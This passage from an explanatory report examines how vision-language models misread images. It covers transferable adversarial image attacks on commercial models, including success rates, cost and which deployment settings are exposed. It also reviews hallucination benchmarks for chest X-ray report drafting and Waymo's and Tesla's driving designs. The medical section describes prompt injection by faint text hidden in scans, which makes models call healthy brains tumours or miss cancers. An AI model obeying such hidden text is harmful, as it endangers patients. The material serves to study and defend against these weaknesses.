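Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA but more robust, because its accuracy loss stayed at around 10 points even with very large perturbation budgets. At a budget of 8/255, however, Llama lost more than LLaVA, both in percentage points and as a share of its original score. Llama's score on unaltered images was also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports for VQA v2, and they suspect their own setup was the cause. The experiment shows that both models are vulnerable, but not which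 is safer.

The last two rows are better evidence that a more accurate model is not always more robust. On Spatial-MM, which tests spatial reasoning, Gemma 4 was far more accurate than LLaVA-1.5 but lost 14 points under attack, while LLaVA lost 3. However, LLaVA had less accuracy to lose. The accuracy that remains matters more to a user than the size of the drop, and Gemma 4 was still more accurate under attack than LLaVA was without one.

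### Why an attack on one model can work on another

Many VLMs use the same few image encoders or close relatives of them. If an attacker makes an encoder represent a dog as a cat, every product built on that encoder starts from the same error. Banerjee and Saifuddin computed their changes to images from the encoder alone, without the questions, so one altered image could spoil the answers to many questions. Malik and colleagues also concluded that most of the damage passes through the encoder.

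Altered images can also fool models that don't produce text. Pulfer (2025), in *Task Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder. A classifier built on the encoder labelled an altered picture of a horse as a cat, and the same picture also fooled a system that marks out the objects in an image. An alteration designed only for the second system did not change the classifier's answer.

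Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their encoders, so an attacker has to develop the alteration using other encoders. Nie, Zhang and colleagues used three openly available versions of CLIP in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026). They altered each picture so that all three versions represented it much like a different, target picture. A change that works on several encoders may exploit features that the hidden one shares.

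On six leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, the attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases when changes to the image were limited to 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. It still succeeded about 60% of the time at 16/255 when it used only one version of CLIP.

The test for success here was loose. A language model compared the victim's descriptions of the altered picture and the target, and any similarity score above 0.5 out of 1 counted. A description could therefore match the target's main subject and get much of the rest wrong. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that with a threshold of 0.9, a different attack succeeded in only 3% to 15% of cases on commercial models. ("MLLM", for multimodal large language model, is another name for a VLM.) Attackers can often change the main subject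 a model describes, but they can seldom control the whole description.

Partial transfer is enough for someone who only wants the model to be wrong. In tests by Nie and colleagues, altering the pictures cut the six models' average accuracy on questions about the originals from 60.7% to 16.1%.

Transfer also varies between models. The same attack succeeded 95.5% of the time on LLaVA v1.6, which uses a CLIP encoder, but 49.2% of the time on ByteDance's Seed 2.0. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found a similar spread with attacks that alter both the image and the accompanying text. These attacks succeeded about 90% of the time on a version of LLaVA and between 50% and 67% on two Qwen models. A shared or similar encoder is the natural explanation for LLaVA's high rates, but neither study isolates the encoder's effect from other differences between the models.

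Newer models are not reliably harder to fool. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran one attack on successive models with the same 1,000 pairs of pictures and a budget of 16/255. The success rate fell from 69.6% on GPT-5.5 to between 55.7% and 61.4% on three versions of GPT-5.6, and from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5. But it rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that another attack's success rate rose from 69.2% on Claude 4.6 to 76.5% on Claude 4.7. These companies have since released newer models, which may do better or worse.

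Attacks are also improving. Against GPT-5.4, a method published in 2025 succeeded 29.1% of the time, while Nie and colleagues reached 77.2% with the same three encoders and budget. More reasoning did not reliably protect the model. The attack succeeded on GPT-5.5 in 64% of cases without reasoning and 70% with a high level of reasoning. The difference is small, but a model that starts reasoning from a false representation of the image has little information with which to correct it.

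### Could this happen outside a laboratory?

Many of these experiments give the attacker advantages that a real attacker might lack, such as access to the model's parameters, exact control of the pixels or unlimited attempts. Whether that makes the results unrealistic depends on where the model is used.

| Setting | Does the attacker have the parameters? | Can they set exact pixel values? | Can they test many images? |
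|---|---|---|---|
| Public service that accepts uploads | Usually not | Yes | Yes, unless the provider intervenes |
| Product built on a published model | Yes, by downloading the model | Only if they supply the file | Yes, on their own copy |
| Vehicle or robot with its own camera | Usually not | No, only place things in the scene | Perhaps, by buying one |
| Closed hospital or military network | Only if it uses a published model | Only with inside help, a break-in or a file accepted from outside | Rarely |

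Keeping a model's parameters secret protects it less than it seems to, because attacks can transfer from one model to another. Nie and colleagues needed about four minutes per image on a single high-end gaming graphics card, and prepared the images without querying the target model. Some other black-box attacks send the target many slightly different images and learn from its answers. A provider could notice those queries, and an outsider can't send them to a model on a closed network. But an attacker who knows the network runs a model that is also sold publicly can rehearse on the public version.

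Attacks that require exact control of the pixels are realistic whenever the attacker supplies the file. The clearest case is content moderation, where software screens uploaded pictures. When Nie and colleagues altered violent, sexual and other prohibited images, GPT-5.5 recognised 9.1% of them as unsafe, down from 76.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 1.0%, down from 65.7%.

Altered pictures can still fool a model after a website has processed them. Ordinary JPEG compression only reduced the average success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack on six commercial models from 85.5% to 80.3%. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows altered pictures that still worked when uploaded through the normal browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three described a panda as a dog. These are selected examples, so they don't give a success rate.

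The objection is strongest for systems that take their own pictures, because an outsider can't add an invisible pattern to the file, and someone who has already broken in may have easier ways to do harm. Patches are still possible, though they have to work despite changes in distance, angle and light. An attacker can use writing without knowing the model's secret parameters, controlling pixels or making repeated attempts, so it can be tried in any of the four settings, as long as the words reach the model.

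## How often do models misread medical images, and what harm can follow?

In tests on chest X-rays, most reports written by general-purpose VLMs contain at least one mistake. Hospitals mostly trial specialist models instead, and a radiologist edits and signs each draft. Researchers have published much less about how often those drafts are wrong.

### Where hospitals use report-drafting models

In the United States, radiology practices use report-drafting models only in research. According to *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026), these studies are approved by institutional review boards, the committees that oversee research on people. Companies cannot sell the tools until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises them.

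Three companies have a "breakthrough device designation" from the FDA for such a tool. Hall (2026) reported Cognita's in March in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*. Aidoc announced one in June for First Read, limited to detecting and describing four life-threatening findings. Harrison.ai followed in November. A designation gives a company regular contact with the agency and a faster review, but not permission to sell the device. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company calls its product investigational and says that only 16% of designated devices have ever reached the market. As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have cleared a drafting tool.

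Cleared detection software differs from software that drafts reports. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a system that the FDA cleared in September. It is built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, but it marks suspected abnormalities on the X-ray and leaves the report to the radiologist. Aidoc has products of both kinds. AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI* notes that First Read, which drafts report text, has the same underlying architecture as the company's cleared tool for sorting abdominal CT scans by urgency. That tool's clearance is not evidence that First Read's sentences are accurate.

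South Korea went further in June 2026, when its regulator approved M4CXR, which drafts chest X-ray reports, as a Class 3 medical device (Kim, 2026, *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*). By September its maker, DeepNoid, had a contract with a 1,050-bed university hospital (Kim, 2026, *DEEPNOID Inc. Supplies AI X-Ray Report Generation Solution*). DeepNoid had planned a retrospective trial to win approval, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deepnoid Receives MFDS Approval for Clinical Trial Plan of Generative AI 'M4CXR'*. Such a trial runs the software on old images, so it cannot show what happens to patients when doctors act on the drafts.

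M4CXR could be useful for screening out normal X-rays. At the product's launch, Kim Sung-hyun, a radiologist who had tested it, said that about 95 of every 100 X-rays from health check-ups are normal, so a reader who could trust the software would need to look at only five (조, 2026, *촤우식 딥노이드 "의료 AI 선도기업 될 것"…M4CXR 상용화가 출발점*, ZDNet Korea). Missed abnormalities would be the most serious errors in that use. Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 X-rays, 50 of them abnormal, and the model labels a tenth of the abnormal ones as normal (a rate invented for illustration). Five patients would then be told that their X-rays were normal, although no specialist had examined them closely.

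### What HalluCXR counted

HalluCXR, a May 2026 benchmark by Wang and Li, evaluates the unedited output of six models on 856 X-rays from 220 patients at one institution. Each model responded to three separate requests about every X-ray, giving 15,408 outputs in total. The requests were to describe all the findings, answer a yes/no question about one finding, and give a differential diagnosis, which is a list of possible explanations.

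Wang and Li used a keyword program to compare each output with twelve labels, such as "pleural effusion" and "fracture", which software had extracted from the original radiologists' reports. The program recorded a hallucination if the model reported an absent finding or omitted a confirmed one. It did not penalise the model for mentioning or omitting a finding the radiologist had been unsure about. A language model also graded most of the outputs for severity, giving the top grade to errors that could lead to the wrong treatment or a missed finding.

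The table gives the percentage of outputs with at least one error.

| Model | All three tasks | Describe findings | Yes/no question | Differential diagnosis | Severe errors, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9 | 79.1 | 27.6 | 79.1 | 36.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1 | 81.7 | 20.9 | 98.8 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.1 | 86.9 | 29.8 | 96.5 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2 | 95.7 | 20.8 | 97.2 | 43.0 |
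| InternVL2 | 76.6 | 97.2 | 33.9 | 98.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | 82.3 | 83.2 | 65.0 | 98.8 | 80.2 |

The headline range of 61.9% to 82.3% comes from averaging results across three quite different tasks. The range is 79.1% to 97.2% for the task closest to drafting a report.

Wang and Li count a report as hallucinated if even one of its twelve findings is wrong, so those numbers don't mean the models were wrong about almost everything. If a model had a 10% chance of error on each finding, and the errors were independent, $1 - 0.9^{12}$, or 72%, of its reports would contain at least one error. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, instead judge each phrase separately and leave out omitted findings. By their definition, a report with one false phrase out of twenty has a hallucination rate of 5%, while Wang and Li would count the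 whole report as hallucinated. A doctor might reasonably want both figures, since Wang and Li's predicts how many reports need a correction and Zou and Zhou's predicts how much of each report does.

The models tended to invent common findings and miss rarer ones, including 71.2% of the pneumothoraxes and 75.0% of the fractures. These two percentages are rough because only 21 X-rays had a confirmed pneumothorax and 18 a confirmed fracture. Mistakes in the extracted labels could also have inflated them.

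### Severe errors on normal X-rays

Wang and Li conclude that models hallucinate most severely on normal X-rays, because 51.9% of the errors on these X-rays received the top severity grade, compared with 27.4% to 43.8% in the groups with abnormalities. These percentages appear to be shares of errors, not of X-rays. As a share of outputs, severe errors were most common on normal X-rays for only one of the six models, Gemini 3 Flash, which made one in 66.7% of its outputs on them. For BiomedCLIP and Qwen2-VL, normal X-rays had the lowest rate of severe errors.

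So an error on a normal X-ray is more likely to be dangerous, but most of the models did not make dangerous errors more often on normal X-rays than on abnormal ones. This is roughly what one would expect, because a normal X-ray has no findings to miss, so the errors on it are mostly invented diseases. Asking the models for a differential diagnosis may have made this worse, because it prompts them to list diseases even when the patient has none.

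The severity figures also depend on a language model that grades strictly. When two of the researchers checked 210 outputs by hand, they found 38 without a hallucination, but the model had flagged 34 of these. Wang and Li report that the model's severity grades were within one point of the human grades in 97.1% of cases. This is a weak test on a three-point scale, because only confusing the lowest grade with the highest would fail it. The exact rates of severe error are less reliable than the keyword counts, which agreed much better with the human annotators.

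### Yes/no questions and stated confidence

Error rates were much lower on yes/no questions, and Wang and Li recommend them as an easy way to reduce hallucination. Much of the improvement comes from how the test is built. A yes/no question covers one finding, so there is less to get wrong. Also, the correct answer was "yes" for 79% of the questions, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been wrong 21% of the time, about as often as LLaVA-NeXT (20.9%) and Gemini 3 Flash (20.8%).

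Balanced accuracy averages how often a model is right when a finding is present and how often it is right when the finding is absent, so guessing scores 50%. LLaVA-NeXT scored 50.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 52.7%. GPT-5.1 and BiomedCLIP scored highest, at about 74%. Qwen2-VL usually answered "no" and recognised only 20.8% of the findings that were present.

The models' own confidence ratings were not much help in spotting hallucinations. Qwen2-VL gave a rating of 100% for 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those contained a hallucination. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.725 for Qwen2-VL, 0.411 for GPT-5.1 and 0.113 for Gemini 3 Flash. A single rating for a whole report is also hard to interpret, since confidence can differ between findings on the heart and the lungs.

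Answer length looked like a better warning sign of hallucination, but mostly because yes/no answers are short and usually right. Outputs with hallucinations averaged 1,297 characters, and those without averaged 402. In a random pair with one output of each kind, the hallucinated one is longer about 78% of the time. Among open descriptions alone, this falls to 64.5%, which would not help a radiologist much in deciding which drafts to distrust.

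### Six models voting

Wang and Li also combined the six models and reported a finding only if enough of them agreed on it.

| Rule for reporting a finding | Absent findings reported (%) | Real findings missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one model reports it | 32.9 | 12.4 |
| At least two | 14.9 | 30.0 |
| At least three | 5.4 | 53.0 |
| At least four | 0.8 | 72.7 |
| Votes weighted by each model's calibration | 9.9 | 35.8 |
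| Votes weighted by past accuracy on each finding | 5.0 | 51.9 |

The study's advertised 84.8% cut in fabrication is the drop from 32.9% to 5.0%. The baseline for that drop is every finding mentioned by any of six models, not the output of a single model. Nobody would accept all of those findings, so the comparison makes the method look better than it should.

The rule that reduces fabrication most also misses more than half of the real findings, as the last column shows. When each X-ray is checked for twelve findings, even a 5.4% fabrication rate would mean an average of about 0.65 invented findings per normal X-ray, if the rate were the same on normal X-rays. Of the rules tested, weighting the votes by calibration gave the best balance between fabricated and missed findings, but it still missed over a third of the real ones.

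HalluCXR has other limits that affect what a hospital can conclude from it. None of the six models is a product built for drafting radiology reports, and the open models ran in a compressed form that may have made them somewhat less accurate. The models were given one frontal image and no history, whereas a radiologist would normally have the patient's history and earlier images. The two people who checked the outputs were trained in clinical informatics and were not radiologists. HalluCXR gives hospitals good reason not to paste X-rays into a general-purpose model and file the answer, but it is poor evidence about Cognita's or Aidoc's error rate.

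### Drafts in live hospital use

The best evidence that AI-drafted reports can help comes from a twelve-hospital system in the US. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025), Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues followed radiologists there from November 2023 to April 2024 as they began using drafts from a model trained on the hospitals' records. The model was small by current standards, with about 211 million parameters. It received the new X-ray, an earlier one for comparison and the reason for the examination, and usually finished a draft in three seconds. The radiologist then corrected and signed the draft.

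The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays read with a draft from the model against 11,980 the same radiologists had read before they had it. Average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. A control group of radiologists without the model did not speed up over the same period, so a general trend is an unlikely explanation. However, the study was not randomised, and radiologists selected the draft template themselves, so they may have used it more on X-rays where they expected it to work.

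Accuracy did not measurably change. Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no significant difference. Radiologists later added a correction to 16 of the unassisted reports and 17 of the assisted ones. These results are reassuring about frequent errors, but the ratings could easily miss rare ones. Only 400 of the rated reports were assisted, so if drafts introduced a dangerous error into one report in 1,000, the sample would most likely contain none.

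Huang and colleagues' finding of "no difference in accuracy" and HalluCXR's 80% or 90% can both be correct, because they measure different things. Huang and colleagues' ratings apply to the report after a radiologist has edited it. The edits were substantial. For a typical chest X-ray, the number of words changed, added or deleted was 31% of the draft's length, and for other body parts it was 63%. Nobody separated corrections of fact from changes of wording, so the draft's own error rate remains unclear.

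The study measured one kind of error directly. For eleven weeks, a program scanned the model's drafts for unexpected pneumothoraxes that needed urgent attention, without showing its alerts to doctors. Among 97,651 X-rays there were 33 such cases, and the program flagged 24, or 72.7%. In eight of the nine it missed, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain. The program raised 78 alerts in all, and 56 of those X-rays showed a pneumothorax of some kind.

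When a finding is rare, a hospital can tolerate few fabrications. If the program had falsely reported an urgent pneumothorax on 5% of the remaining X-rays, it would have produced about 4,900 false alarms alongside the 24 real ones. Its actual false-alarm rate was below 0.1%. A specialist model can evidently fabricate findings far less often than the general-purpose models in HalluCXR, at least for one finding and with extra software that filters the alerts.

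Most of the published figures for the newer commercial products come from the companies. Cognita's owner reports an 18% gain in reading efficiency and improvements of 16% to 65% in detecting various findings. Harrison.ai reports that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study, and that they contained 63% of the abnormalities that radiologists working alone had missed. The last figure means little without the rate of false findings, because a model that listed every possible disease on every X-ray would catch 100% of missed abnormalities.

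DeepNoid puts M4CXR's agreement with radiologists' reports at 96.6%, against 97.6% for radiologists. At the launch that 조 covered, Kim Sung-hyun said he thought the real figure was somewhat lower, and compared the software's ability to pinpoint findings to that of a doctor in the second or third year of specialist training. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring and precisely locating findings, can still hallucinate, and differ considerably.

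Independent testing of medical VLMs is still limited. *Trustworthiness Evaluation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) found 34 peer-reviewed studies that tested some aspect of these models' trustworthiness. Nine measured hallucination, two measured calibration and two addressed safety. Only five checked whether the model used the image at all, which matters because some models answer well without one. Testing is difficult partly because a free-text report can contain thousands of different findings, far more than a company can test one by one.

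### Text hidden in a scan

Someone who wants a model to misread a scan can write a false report into the image. *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models* (Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 600 brain MRI studies and ten VLMs, none of them validated for diagnosis. (OCR, or optical character recognition, is the reading of text in images.) The models had to decide whether each scan showed a tumour. Across 27,000 calls, the study compared their answers on clean scans with their answers on scans containing a false report, either visible or too faint for people to notice.

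| Condition (median of ten models) | Accuracy | Healthy scans called tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Clean scan | 69% | 41% |
| Visible false report | not given | 100% |
| Hidden text | 43% | 84% |
| Hidden text, with a warning in the prompt | 56% | 67% |

With the visible report, all ten models called every healthy scan a tumour. That result is less damning than it looks, because someone who submits a scan with a radiologist's report printed on it might want the report taken into account, and the models could not check who wrote it. The hidden text is a more serious problem because a person checking the image would see nothing wrong. Instructing the models to distrust such text helped only partly, and three still called every healthy scan a tumour.

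The clean-scan row shows that the models reported tumours in about 41% of healthy brains even without hidden text, so the hidden text roughly doubled an error rate that was already unacceptable. The experiment cannot settle whether a model good enough for hospital use would be misled less often, or more often because it reads small text even more reliably.

An attacker can also try to hide a disease. In a 2025 study in *Nature Communications*, Jan Clusmann and colleagues made 594 prompt-injection attacks on four models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to make them overlook tumours in cancer imaging. All four were vulnerable, including to text that human observers would not readily notice. Missing a tumour is worse for the patient than reporting a false one, because it doesn't lead to the further tests that a false report usually does.

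### Who could alter a scan, and why?

The attacker has to get at the file between the scanner and the model. Hospital staff, contractors who handle images, and intruders on the network can all do this. In 2019, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues intercepted and altered CT scans on a hospital's working network, with the hospital's permission. In a separate test, they used AI to add or remove lung cancers in scans, and fooled three radiologists and a detection program.

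That experiment involved no VLM, and it raises a fair objection to worrying about hidden text. An intruder who can edit scans can instead add a convincing tumour that will deceive the radiologist too, or may be able to change the written report directly. Hidden text deceives only the model, because a radiologist who opens the image will see a healthy brain.

Adding text to a scan takes only an image editor and no knowledge of anatomy, so people who could never forge a tumour could do it. The most plausible attackers supply the image themselves but have no access to the report, such as a patient who brings scans on a disc, a claimant who uploads an X-ray to an insurer's website, or a clinic that sends images out for an automated second opinion. They would usually want money, as in the billing fraud that Finlayson and colleagues imagined, though a patient might also want sick leave or a prescription.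 Extortion or an attempt to harm a particular person is also possible, but an attacker with the access needed for either could use other methods.

Text in an image can also mislead a model by accident. Hospital images often carry legitimate markings, such as names, dates, measurements and arrows. If a model gives text priority over what the scan shows, a note left over from an earlier examination could cause it to misread the scan.

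### What one false finding can cost

A model can put the false sentence "There is a right-sided pneumothorax" in the radiologist's template seconds after the X-ray. If the radiologist is busy and finds the sentence plausible, they sign the report and perhaps phone the ward. The team there may treat the patient without looking at the X-ray themselves, inserting a tube or catheter into the chest even though the lung is healthy.

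Niazi and colleagues' patient, whose heart stopped after such a procedure, shows how serious the harm can be. A radiologist made that mistake without any AI. When a VLM writes the draft, the radiologist has an extra chance to catch the error, but how much this protects patients depends on how carefully the radiologist checks the draft.

Most invented findings would do less damage. A false report of a hazy area in the lung might lead to a CT scan, which costs money, exposes the patient to radiation and causes some days of anxiety. The scan would normally show that the finding was false, but it may also reveal a harmless irregularity that leads to further tests. The original error also stays in the patient's record, which matters more as models begin to read those records. Harrison.ai's software takes in earlier reports along with the new image, so a false finding that a radiologist signed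 could contribute to another.

### What one missed finding can cost

A missed finding can harm a patient by delaying treatment. Huang and colleagues describe two patients whose pneumothorax went unnoticed at first. One was sent home after the preliminary reading in the emergency department missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later, after a senior radiologist had looked at the X-ray. The other was already in hospital for suspected pneumonia, and the care team learned of the pneumothorax only when the patient's oxygen level dropped suddenly, 11 hours after the X-ray.

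The model caused neither delay. The program scanning its drafts flagged both cases, but it was running silently, so nobody saw the alerts. Both cases support using such models, provided the models work. They also show what would happen if a draft left out a large pneumothorax and the radiologist signed it. The patient would go home, and this time the second reader might start from the same draft.

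Omitted findings are harder to catch than invented ones. When a draft report mentions a pneumothorax that isn't there, the radiologist can check the X-ray for it and may catch the error. A report that omits a real one still reads as complete, so the radiologist has to search the whole image to find it, which is the work the draft was supposed to save.

Liability for the harm is unsettled. At the M4CXR launch, Kim Sung-hyun listed the open problems as hallucinated content in drafts, responsibility for medical accidents, the lack of legal standards for missed findings, and excessive reliance on AI. A patient would most obviously blame the radiologist who signed the report, and the hospital and the software company may each cite that signature to do the same. Stored records could help or hurt the radiologist's defence. The system that Huang and colleagues studied kept every draft alongside the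 final report, so a lawyer could find out whether the radiologist had accepted a false finding or deleted a true one.

Harrison.ai states that its software has processed more than 16 million studies in over 20 countries with no serious incidents reported. These figures cover all the company's work, not just its new drafting tool. A missed tumour would be counted as an incident only if someone discovered the tumour, went back to the old X-ray, connected the miss with the software and reported it.

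## What happens when cars and robots rely on a model that can misread a scene?

A car that acts on a misread scene may have only seconds to correct the mistake, and at 50 km/h it travels 14 metres every second. The harm therefore depends on how directly the model controls the car. Developers use two main designs. In one, a VLM advises a faster system that does the driving. In the other, a single network turns camera images into a driving action.

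### A VLM that advises, or a network that drives

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses the first design and describes its parts in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. A sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) so that the car can react quickly. A driving VLM, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, examines the camera images for rare or complicated situations. Both feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. A separate validation layer checks that path before the car follows it.

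Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire. The lanes beside it may be clear, so a system that checks only for free space could drive past, but the VLM can prompt the car to take another route or turn round. Such a hint may be an embedding, which is a list of numbers, instead of a sentence. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows the decoder receiving the VLM's embeddings, so an engineer can't check every hint just by reading it.

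In the second design, a single end-to-end network turns raw sensor data into a path or steering commands. Researchers call a network of this kind a vision-language-action model, or VLA, when it is built around a VLM. Many end-to-end networks contain no VLM, so a failure in one of those is not automatically evidence about VLAs, or vice versa.

In August 2026, Waymo explained its reasons for the first design in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. The company argues that VLMs reason well about unusual scenes but are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness. It is also hard to tell why a pure end-to-end network chose a dangerous path. Waymo therefore checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks them. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no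 AI shortcut to self-driving* that "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". The consequences of an error on the road cannot be undone the way a chatbot user can refresh the page. He added that the pure end-to-end systems Waymo tried did not meet its safety standard at its operating scale.

Developers of end-to-end systems, such as Tesla and Wayve, reply that dividing the work between modules causes its own errors. If one module passes the planner only a list of objects, the planner can't use anything the list leaves out. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued in October 2025 that many ordinary choices, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or cross briefly into an empty oncoming lane, are too hard to write down as rules. A network can learn them from human driving. Wayve argues that a car that learns to drive without detailed maps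 can move to a new city without waiting for engineers to map it.

The two approaches overlap. Waymo also trains its parts together from end to end, and its decoder receives embeddings as well as lists of objects. An end-to-end developer could add an independent check. The two sides disagree about whether a car needs a check from outside the main network at the moment it acts. Waymo's validation layer, which provides this check, can also make mistakes because it is partly an AI system.

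Waymo's strongest argument is its safety record. Tsui reports that by December 2025 its cars had driven more than 170 million miles with no human driver. Compared with an average human driver over the same distance in the same cities, they had 82% to 92% fewer crashes in each of three categories: those that set off an airbag, those that injured someone, and those that caused serious injury or worse. Waymo made these comparisons itself, and it has a commercial interest in standards that reward long experience. The figures also cover the whole car, including its lidar, radar, maps and checks, so they don't show how often the VLM was wrong or how often another part of the system made up for its errors.

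### Does the model look at the road?

Researchers usually test a driving VLM by asking it questions about photographs of traffic. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, which was used to test 12 models on clean images, images with 15 kinds of damage such as fog and lens dirt, and completely black images. The models at first looked robust because the damage barely changed most of their scores, although it lowered human volunteers' scores considerably.

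GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score on open questions when given the black images, so robustness was not the main reason. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about what a particular car or pedestrian was doing. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
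| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |

People scored 93.3% on the clean images. The questions named the camera and gave the object's position in the frame, which was often enough for a model to guess the movement. Xie and colleagues drew their questions from a dataset in which "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own next move, though they rebalanced the answers for DriveBench.

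Qwen2-VL-72B may be the best model in the table for a car, even though its score fell the most and a ranking by robustness would put it last. Its below-chance score suggests that it often declined to answer, which is what a driver would want from a system whose camera has failed. The models in the table are old, but *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) reports the same pattern in six open models. They relied heavily on the wording of the question, responded little when the weather in the scene changed, and made confident driving decisions without any image.

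Degraded images lower a model's accuracy more when the question requires the image. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) added glare, fog, motion blur and lens obstructions to images from several test sets. No model's accuracy fell by more than about two percentage points on questions from the French driving theory test, many of which a person could partly answer from knowledge of the rules. Glare lowered accuracy much more on questions about which objects were present, how many there were and where they were.

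| Model | Correct, clean (%) | Correct, glare (%) | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 | 29.5 | 49.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 | 29.8 | 54.7 | 63.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 | 37.2 | 29.5 | 40.4 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B (driving) | 50.0 | 45.1 | 19.1 | 21.9 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B (driving) | 35.3 | 36.4 | 23.8 | 22.0 |

Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, given here in percentage points. If Qwen3.5 was overconfident throughout, as the size of the gap suggests, its average confidence was about 92% on clean images and 93% in glare, even though it got far more answers wrong in glare. A car that slowed down only when its model's confidence was low would therefore not have slowed down in glare.

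Some of the lost accuracy was unavoidable because the simulated glare could hide the object in question. The right answer would then be that the object can't be seen, but the test gives no credit for that answer. The five models are also small enough to run in a vehicle, so larger ones may do better.

Other tests count wrong descriptions directly. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) reports at least one hallucination in 77.1% of GPT-4o's responses and 71.3% of GPT-4.5-preview's. These errors include both invented and overlooked objects, so the figures are a poor guide to how often either model would make a car brake unnecessarily.

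*Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (Cheng and Li, 2026) compared vision-language models' descriptions of scenes with semantic segmentation, a more established technique that labels each pixel as road, pedestrian, sign and so on. Cheng and Li darkened, blurred or partly covered photographs of city streets and gave them to both kinds of system. In the darkest images, one segmentation model's score fell from 0.77 to 0.26 out of 1. The share of invented objects in the descriptions did not track the segmentation scores. For CLIP, which picks objects from a list, it rose from 17% to as much as 25% in blurred images and fell to around 10% when part of the view was covered.

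Cheng and Li tested segmentation models and vision-language models (VLMs) on the same damaged photographs, but the VLMs never received the segmentation results. The experiment therefore can't establish their conclusion that modest damage to segmentation can induce severe failures in VLMs. Even on undamaged images, the three VLMs failed to mention at least one kind of safety-critical object in 72% to 94% of scenes. That measure is strict, since omitting a traffic sign in a street full of pedestrians counts as a failure. The study does give developers a reason to test the VLM separately, because a good segmentation score is weak evidence that the VLM will describe the scene correctly.

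### From a wrong description to a wrong path

A wrong description causes harm only when it changes what the car does. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the paths that vision-language-action models (VLAs) choose, using NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded drives, which scores a four-second plan from 0 to 100.

Degraded images lowered the leading models' scores only slightly. ReCogDrive-8B scored 90.9 on clean images, 89.2 on blurred ones and 90.4 at half brightness. AutoVLA fell further, from 89.5 on clean images to 80.4 at half brightness. Scores on clean images predicted poorly how models would rank in bad conditions. Across eleven systems, simulated snow reversed the order of 17 out of 55 pairs.

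The score is an average over thousands of scenes, so a nine-point drop could include severe failures in some of them. Even a small change of path can be decisive. In some scenes, two plans that stayed within a metre of each other differed by 50 points or more. If every affected plan had gone from a perfect score to zero, AutoVLA's loss in the dark would mean failure in about nine scenes out of 100.

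A planner may also score well on damaged images without relying much on vision. It usually receives the car's speed and a navigation command, which are often enough to predict the car's path over the next four seconds. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work on another benchmark in which planners barely got worse when their cameras went blank. NAVSIM also keeps other road users on their recorded paths whatever the tested car does, so an early mistake can't develop into a worse situation.

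### Attacks in simulation and on recorded video

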